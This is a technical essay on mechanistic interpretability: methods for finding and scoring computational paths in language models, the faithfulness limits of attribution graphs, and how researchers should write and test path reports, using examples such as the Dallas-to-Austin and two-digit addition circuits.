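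The search misses some paths that the formula can measure, such as f→b→y, which runs through the backup feature b. The search first considers b→y. Since b is off, removing its output changes nothing, so the search drops b→y and never reaches f→b→y. A counterfactual prompt on which b is active would avoid this, provided that the search also kept paths with negative scores.

Brunello and colleagues considered searching forward from the embeddings, but then the effect of an unfinished path depends on everything above it. A gradient-based shortcut worked badly in the early layers, where wrong choices do the most damage. The backward search has a drawback too, since the computation it needs grows exponentially as the threshold falls.

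#### The benchmark results

The first test of IPE compared its results with the known GPT-2 circuit for prompts like "Alice and Bob went to the store". IPE recovered 97.5% of the circuit's nodes and 47.6% of its edges. Zero ablation and counterfactual replacement found somewhat different nodes, and only the two sets combined included every node in the circuit. The list of causes therefore depends partly on what replaces the original signal.

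They also entered IPE in the shared task described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). The task scores circuits of nine sizes by how closely they reproduce the full model's preference for the right answer. The score is a distance, so 0 is best. EAP-IG, in the last column, is a fast gradient method that scores edges.

| Model and task | IPE, zero | IPE, counterfactual | Random | EAP-IG |
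|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.05 |

On GPT-2, the counterfactual version was among the best methods, but it had an advantage because the benchmark also uses counterfactual prompts. On Qwen, it performed much closer to random than to EAP-IG. Brunello and colleagues suspect that the search found too few edges, since Qwen has more layers and therefore far more paths.

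These scores are weak evidence of whether whole paths are better than edges, because the benchmark accepts only nodes and edges. Brunello and colleagues had to score each edge by adding up the scores of the paths that use it, which discards the information that distinguishes a set of paths from a subgraph. Ordinary edge patching also reached 0.02 on GPT-2, so tracing whole paths gave no visible improvement there.

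Treeify can already isolate a single path, although Brunello and colleagues say that existing path-patching techniques remove sets of paths that share edges. Their description is true of edge patching. IPE's contribution is an automatic search that scores each candidate path with little compute.

### Skill paths

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, look for paths that belong to a general skill, such as induction, instead of a single prompt. They also say that path patching can only remove nodes or edges, which doesn't fit the method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define. Their own method, which they apply to GPT-2 small, has three steps:

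1. Split each layer into 29 parts that add up exactly to its output. Of these, 26 are the units from which they build paths, such as an attention head or a head followed by the MLP.
2. Prune the resulting graph with an existing circuit-finding tool, for every 10 samples separately.
3. Repeat the pruning on two altered versions of each text, one that keeps the background without the skill and one that keeps only the last token. A path's score is the share of samples in which it survives for the original text and for neither altered version.

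Like UNPACK's control prompts, the third step removes paths that would appear whether or not the model needed the skill. However, the score is a frequency, so a path that makes a small difference on many samples can outrank one that makes a large difference on a few.

The first step has to deal with the MLP's nonlinearity. If an MLP receives u + v, its output usually isn't MLP(u) + MLP(v). Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore add a compensation term for the difference:

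MLP(u + v) = MLP(u) + MLP(v) + compensation

This equation is always true because the compensation is defined to make it true. For the two paths into t, each input of 3 is too small to activate the feature by itself, so the first two terms are zero and the compensation is the entire 6. The paths include only the 26 main units, not the compensation. An exact decomposition can therefore attribute none of an effect to the two paths that jointly produce it.

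To test the skill paths, the researchers removed them and checked whether the model still gave its original answer, using 500 samples per skill. It almost never did, whereas removing about 500 random paths had much less effect. This supports the claim that the selected paths matter. A harder comparison would remove paths of similar strength from other skills, since many random paths may have hardly any effect.

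Each skill's set contained between 325 and 622 paths. Skill paths cannot reproduce the full output by themselves, because the method deliberately excludes the background and last-token paths that the model also needs.

### How well influence predicts effects

These methods measure effects by running interventions. We would like to read the effects from an attribution graph instead and run only a few checks. Ameisen and colleagues tested how well this works by removing every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time.

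The first measurement was how much removing each feature changed the model's output distribution. A feature's influence on the logits, which counts all its paths, predicted this change best, followed by the direct edge from the feature to the logit and then the feature's activation. This is good evidence that the indirect paths contain information about which features affect the output.

They then removed each feature, measured how much later features changed, and compared those changes with the feature's influence on them. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.72 on average. In the plotted examples, few pairs of features had high influence and no effect, or low influence and a large effect.

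This is a fairly strong result, but it concerns pairs of features, not individual paths. Influence adds up every path from one feature to another, so the total could be about right even if the paths are ranked wrongly. The comparison also ignored the sign of the effect. The researchers froze attention patterns during the interventions, so the comparison couldn't reveal effects that work by changing those patterns, which the graph also misses.

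#### Why direct effects prove little

Suppose the graph has a path in which feature A activates B, B activates C, and C raises the logit. If we suppress A, B will fall almost automatically, as Ameisen and colleagues point out, so seeing it fall does little to confirm the first edge. With attention frozen, A's decoder vector acts on B's encoder vector through fixed weights, which are the same weights used to compute the edge. If the intervention ends at B's layer, B is guaranteed to fall.

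We learn more from what happens to C and the logit, because the graph's predictions can fail there. After B falls, the original MLPs process the altered signal, and they may respond differently from the features that stand in for them. A backup mechanism might also activate.

A test of a path has to let a change to one feature affect later features on the path. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and adding a change at each one could count its effect twice, because the change at layer 2, for example, may already alter layer 3. Ameisen and colleagues instead use constrained patching, which computes the altered MLP outputs once, fixes them over a range of layers, and lets the model run normally after that. This at least partly overwrites knock-on effects inside the range, so it doesn't properly test a path that lies wholly within the range. Another version recomputes the features at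 every layer, but repeated encoding and decoding can let errors build up.

#### Agreement fades with depth

A broader test is to make the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compare their responses in later layers. One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences then grew with every layer.

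The direction of the response gradually became less accurate, but its size could become very wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation is one reason, because the local replacement model can't rescale the residual stream after a change as the original model does. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction and had worse problems with size, so adding features doesn't fix this.

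Predictions about the next layer or two are therefore more trustworthy than predictions about the far end of a long path, and predictions about the direction of an effect are more trustworthy than predictions about its size. In many of their experiments, the researchers had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its original value because setting it to zero didn't change the answer. They also usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layer range with the largest effect. Success under these conditions confirms that a group pushes the output in the expected direction, but not that the number assigned to any one path is accurate.

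### Does explaining the graph explain the model?

Bushnaq and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which they apply to their own attribution graphs as well. Even a perfect account of an attribution graph, they argue, would not be an account of the model's computation. The argument has two main premises:

1. A full explanation of a network's behaviour has to amount to an algorithm that is essentially equivalent to the network's own, so we should be able to write it as a computational graph.
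2. An attribution graph isn't a computational graph. It records how strongly one node influenced another, but not the function that relates them, and we can't use it to compute the output without the original model.

They add that gradient-based attributions can misjudge the size of an influence.

Feature t confirms the second premise. Its node has two incoming edges of 3, an activation of 6 and an outgoing edge of 6. These numbers are consistent with a threshold of either 4 or 2. Removing one path lowers t's contribution by 6 if the threshold is 4, but by only 3 if it is 2. Two models with the same attribution graph can therefore respond differently to the same intervention.

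We could repair this case by printing the threshold next to the node. To cover other prompts, we would also need the inactive features and the rules that produce attention patterns and normalisation. Adding all of these would rebuild the replacement model, which computes outputs but matched the original model's top token on only half of the test prompts. So the premise holds for the graph, and we would still have to test whether the rebuilt model is faithful to the original.

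Gradients can also underestimate a feature's effect. Suppose an attention head gives one position a score of 10 and two others a score of 0, and a single feature supplies the whole 10. The first position gets 99.99% of the attention. The softmax is then saturated, so small changes in the score barely change the attention weight. Multiplying the gradient by 10 gives a predicted drop of about 0.0009 in the attention weight if the feature is removed, but the weight would actually fall by 0.67, to one third. This error comes from how we calculate edges, and better calculations could reduce it. Lu and colleagues, for example, averaged derivatives between two inputs instead of taking them at one point.

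The first premise is the most open to dispute, because it sets the standard for a *full* explanation. Much useful causal knowledge does not meet that standard. A doctor can know that a drug cured a patient by lowering blood pressure without being able to simulate the patient's body.

The best defense of path lists is therefore to make weaker claims from them. For example, "On this prompt, replacing Dallas with Oakland along the path through the Texas features would lower the Austin logit by about 2" is a claim about a path-specific effect. It can be true whether or not we know the function at every node, and we can check it by path patching in the original model. An attribution graph is useful if it often leads us to true claims of this kind, and the correlation of 0.72 suggests that it can. Bushnaq and colleagues themselves consider attribution graphs useful as a basic picture of how information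 flows.

I think this reply works for individual effects, but it narrows the claim considerably. The short graph for "The princess lost her crown" passed the simple test but failed when the unlisted parts changed in other ways. Effects tested separately also don't necessarily add up. Removing either path into t lowers t by 6, and so does removing both, which you couldn't predict from the two separate results without knowing the threshold.

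## How researchers read and check a path report

A path report is a researcher's account of how a model reached a prediction, written to support a claim such as "the model worked out the state and then recalled its capital". Researchers usually want to make claims like this, which are larger than a claim about one path and harder to test. The report lists the main paths, describes what their features seem to represent, and explains how they led to the prediction. Some of this comes from the paths themselves, and the rest from feature labels or the researcher's own interpretation.

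### From graph to claims

The researcher first chooses a target, such as the logit of the predicted token or the difference between that logit and a competing token's. The researcher then traces back from the target, either by following the strongest incoming edges or by running a path search. Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, according to Ameisen and colleagues, so it makes sense to look up features only when a path reaches them.

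The researcher then labels each feature, usually by looking at the texts that activate it, the tokens it directly promotes or suppresses, and the features it connects to. Features at the two ends of a path are the easiest to label. Input features, which are common in early layers, respond to particular tokens. Output features, which are common in late layers, promote particular tokens and have names like "say Austin". Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started with automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

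After grouping features that play the same role, the researcher writes claims of the form "A activates B, which raises the probability of token X". Finally, the researcher changes A or B in the original model and checks whether later features and the output respond as predicted.

The order of these steps matters because a researcher who names a group after seeing what it does can make almost any result look like a confirmation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions. They say that when the method works, a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, though the experiments can take longer.

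### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues published for this prompt, the main groups of features form two branches that meet at "say Austin":

- "Dallas" → "Texas" → "say Austin"
- "capital" → "say a capital" → "say Austin"

The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups also raise the Austin logit directly. Some "Dallas" features connect positively to "Austin" features without going through "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model performs real two-step reasoning alongside a shortcut.

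We can break this conclusion into smaller claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Main source | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Features on "Dallas" support the answer through a second group | Paths | Suppress the "Dallas" features and measure the second group and the logit |
| The second group represents Texas | Labels | Test its features on new texts about Texas and other states |
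| A direct route skips the second group | Paths | Block only the direct route |
| The model infers the state, then recalls its capital | Reader | Substitute another state and predict the new answer |
| The two-step route matters more than the direct one | Reader, unless both have been scored | Compare their strengths, then patch each route separately |

Even the label "Texas" involves some judgement, because one feature in the group responds to text about law and government in Texas. The legal part probably doesn't matter on this prompt, so the short label is reasonable, but the reader has to know the prompt to choose it.

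#### The interventions

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the groups one at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital". Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. This supports the claim that there are two separate branches. The model's answers also changed sensibly, to other state capitals when they suppressed "Dallas" and to words that weren't capitals when they suppressed "say a capital".

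The researchers then traced the same question about Oakland and found a group of California features. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is a stronger test than suppression alone because the two-step explanation predicts that particular answer, whereas many kinds of damage could make "Austin" less likely.

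The result also holds in a smaller model. The August 2025 landscape report, by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, describes both the Texas step and the direct route in Gemma-2 2B. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, demonstrates similar interventions on Neuronpedia. Suppressing the "capital" group changed the answer to "Texas", suppressing the "Texas" group changed it to "Albany", and adding a California feature changed it to "Sacramento". Lin calls the two suppression results strong evidence for the circuit, but not proof.

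#### How much the shortcut matters

These experiments don't establish which route contributes more. Suppressing "Dallas" weakens both routes. Replacing Texas with California leaves the direct route in place, but a strong enough replacement can outweigh it.

For example, suppose Austin gets 2 units of support through Texas and 4 through the direct shortcut from Dallas. Reversing the Texas features turns the 2 into −2, which leaves Austin with a total of 2. If the California features then add 4 to Sacramento, the model answers "Sacramento". The swap succeeds even though most of the original support for Austin came through the shortcut.

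We could separate the routes by removing each one without reversing it. In this example, removing the Texas route would leave 4 of the original 6 units, and removing the direct route would leave 2. A report that claims the model relied mainly on two-step reasoning should include both measurements.

The Austin graph also contains a late feature that tends to be active just before "Austin" but lowers that token's logit. Lindsey and colleagues often see such features and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence, but are unsure of the features' exact role. A list of only the strongest supporting paths would omit this feature.

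### Three routes to "DAG"

The acronym example has three routes to test, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to "DAG" through features for their first letters. Ameisen and colleagues multiplied the activations of each group of features by −1 while keeping attention patterns frozen.

Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial. The "say DA_" group, which promotes outputs starting with "DA", weakened when researchers reversed the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics", as we'd expect if it combines the two letters. These specific effects are more informative than a drop in the "DAG" logit, which could result from almost any serious disruption.

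Researchers can also use the graph to predict where an intervention should stop working. The "Analytics" features act on the logit mostly through the groups "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", which are in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off before layer 13, and then shrink as they extended the intervention to later layers, because constrained patching stops the later groups from responding once they fall inside the chosen range of layers. The method itself causes part of the decline, but the layer where it begins is a useful check on where the next step of the path takes place.

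They also tested the two routes in the Michael Jordan example. Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group had a large effect on the basketball logit and a smaller effect on the other group. This supports the claim that the two routes run in parallel.

The three routes to "DAG" don't fully explain the answer. The model also has to detect that it is completing an acronym and that the prompt already contains the N. Features for both have positive edges to the logit.

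### Parallel routes in addition

Two-digit addition is a good test of labels because researchers can try every case. Ameisen and colleagues plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with *a* and *b* from 0 to 99. In these plots, diagonal lines mean that a feature depends on the sum, and regular grids mean that it depends on something like the final digits.

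Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 with one route for the final digit and two for the size of the sum. The final-digit route passes through what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features, including one for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9. They give a mathematical reason why some intermediate step like this is necessary. Suppose a feature receives separate linear inputs from the two numbers, and let h(a, b) be its pre-activation. Then

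h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, each term on the left is above the threshold, so at least one term on the right must be too. The feature is then also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which sum to 4 and 6. A feature that represents "the sum is 5" for every pair of numbers therefore can't be computed in one step from the two numbers.

When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed to 98. The reversal suppressed the whole final-digit route, including the lookup-table feature and the features for a sum ending in 5, but left the size estimates mostly intact. Reversing the features for the approximate size of either number weakened the rough estimate but not the final-digit route. Together, these results are good evidence that the routes are separate.

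They are weaker evidence about how the model chose the 8. After the matching change to the 9, the model answered 91, which counts against the idea that it adds the remaining digit to itself. I'd drop that idea and accept the claim about separate routes.

In other interventions, reversing the lookup-table features for 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over a range of 5, and reversing the features for a sum of 95 spread them more widely.

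The model's own explanation doesn't match these routes. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got 95, its answer described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

### Checking a claim on other prompts

A label is more convincing if it correctly predicts what happens on a prompt that the researcher didn't use to choose it. Lindsey and colleagues found that the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 was also active in academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960. The year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, so the numbers being added again end in 9 and 6. When they replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This strongly supports the label, because the prompt contains no plus sign and 9 + 9 does end in 8.

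Comparing prompts can also show how two paths work together. In an example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku is given instructions to the effect that it is a preschool student, and a user asks for the square root of 27. The model replies that it doesn't know, although it answers correctly without these instructions. In the graph, features for preschool lead to features for role-playing as a child, which strengthen features for an unknown answer. A feature for problems that are hard to solve also feeds into the unknown-answer features.

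The hard-problem feature is also active when the model plays a graduate student, but the model then answers correctly, so the feature alone isn't enough to cause a refusal. When the model plays a preschooler and is asked for the square root of 25, the feature is inactive and the model answers. Strengthening the feature on that prompt makes a refusal more likely. The refusal therefore seems to depend on both the persona and the difficulty of the problem. A path list for the original prompt would show two supporting paths, but not that neither was enough by itself.

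### Where reading fails

Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes when they labelled addition features from example texts alone, even though addition is unusually easy to check. They thought a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 represented sums ending in 5, because of what came next in the examples. This mistake would hide a step of the path, since the lookup and its result would get the same label. They also had trouble telling apart rough estimates at different scales. Some features seemed to respond to only a few inputs, but those inputs may just have been common in the dataset.

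*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* describes a similar problem with arithmetic in images, where it is hard to distinguish features that carry out a calculation from features that represent its result. More relevant examples can help. Adding 30 sea otter images to the examples made the features in a graph about a sea otter picture much easier to interpret. The paper's interventions use a model with transcoders in place of the MLPs, so they don't directly test whether the original model works the same way.

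Most features are harder to check than addition features. No list of 10,000 prompts covers every reason a model might refuse a request, and Ameisen and colleagues expect labelling mistakes to be much worse for dozens of slightly different refusal features.

A correct label can still give the wrong idea of the model's method. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers in a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues point out that attribution graphs show lookup-table features instead, and say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures like the helix. The lookup table may therefore be how the transcoder approximates a smoother calculation. Changing the lookup features would probably change the answer in either case, so the interventions don't show which method the model uses.

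Readers can also leave out "boring" features, such as those that promote numbers in general on an addition prompt. Lindsey and colleagues consider such features essential to the model's function. A diagram without them can show why the model answered 95 and not 98, but not why it gave a number at all. Using the difference between the 95 and 98 logits as the target would make this choice explicit.

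The published examples are also a selected group, so a reader who sees only the successes will probably expect too much from a new graph. Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate, based on their own judgement, that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the successful cases, they say, the mechanisms they describe are only a small fraction of what the model does. They found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they studied, which could mean that the model doesn't always plan or that the transcoder misses some plans.

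### Human and model readers

We don't know how reliably different people would read the same graph. I found no controlled study in which several readers independently interpreted one graph and then predicted the results of new interventions. The comparisons of human and automatic supernodes described earlier test how well nodes are grouped, but a reader can group nodes well and still explain the graph incorrectly.

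Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues list this kind of evaluation among the open problems in their landscape report. They ask how well language models can interpret attribution graphs, and suggest measuring how long researchers take to get from a new behaviour to a correct explanation with different tools. They also propose training hidden knowledge into a model and testing whether researchers can find it. In these tests, someone knows the right answer, so a persuasive but false explanation would count as a failure.

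The landscape report is fairly positive about attribution graphs for generating hypotheses that more targeted experiments can then test. Replications by several groups produced generally sensible graphs, though some parts were missing or impossible to interpret. But each graph is an "execution trace" of one prompt and doesn't directly reveal a general algorithm, and error nodes often block the important paths. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also recommend simpler methods, such as observing how a model responds to well-chosen prompts.

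Patel and colleagues have taken a first step toward automated reading. They annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, and GPT-5.4 rated how interesting each graph was. They used the ratings to choose ten graphs to review by hand and found two of them interesting. In one, Gemma-2 2B completes "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers are active although the prompt doesn't mention water, and the model goes on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead. But "North Fork" may just be strongly associated with rivers, so an intervention is needed to distinguish the two explanations.

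The automated reader, GPT-5 mini, could also be biased toward the expected explanation because it sees the prompt and the model's top three predictions while it groups features. It is instructed to remove groups about sentence structure and groups with no clear connection to the reasoning or the answer. This filtering makes the graphs easier to read but removes many of their less interesting parts. It may also have helped the method find the intermediate place in 97 of 100 questions about capitals.

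Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their activations raised it. We could test the interpretation of the paths by hiding the prompt and the answer from GPT-5 mini and asking it to work out the question from the paths.

### What to include in the report

A path report should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the analysis and find where it fails. The table lists the main items, with examples from the small graph of two embeddings, three features, an error node and a logit.

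| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The logit, difference or set of tokens explained | The logit of y, which is 8 |
| Scoring rule | How paths were ranked and how their effects were calculated | Ranked by path strength, with signed contributions alongside |
| Pruning | Thresholds, and whether shares were recalculated | No pruning |
| Coverage | The share of embedding-to-logit strength on the listed paths | 78% for the top three |
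| Error nodes | The share of all path strength that starts at them | 22% |
| Opposing paths | The largest negative contributions | e1→f2→f3→y and r→f3→y, at −0.83 each |
| Grouping | The members of each group and the reason for combining them | No groups |
| Prediction | What should change, by how much, and what should stay the same | Removing e1's signal along e1→f1→f3→y lowers y by 2.5 |

Pruning needs particular care when a report compares prompts. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in their multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Comparing only the pruned graphs would lead a researcher to underestimate how much the three computations share.

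The report should also state how many prompts the researcher tried and which interventions failed. For each intervention, it should give the strength, the range of layers and whether the researcher froze attention. If the researcher tried several settings and chose the best, the report should include the other results too.

Predictions should be specific enough to be proved wrong. In the small graph, the paths from e2 contribute 4.67 to the logit, so we might predict that removing e2 will lower the logit by 4.67. But if f2 has a threshold of zero, removing e2 leaves f2 with an input of −1, so its activation falls from 3 to 0 rather than to −1, and the logit falls by only 3.5. If we had predicted only that the logit would fall, the prediction would have seemed correct. Writing down the number beforehand lets us see the error and trace it to f2.
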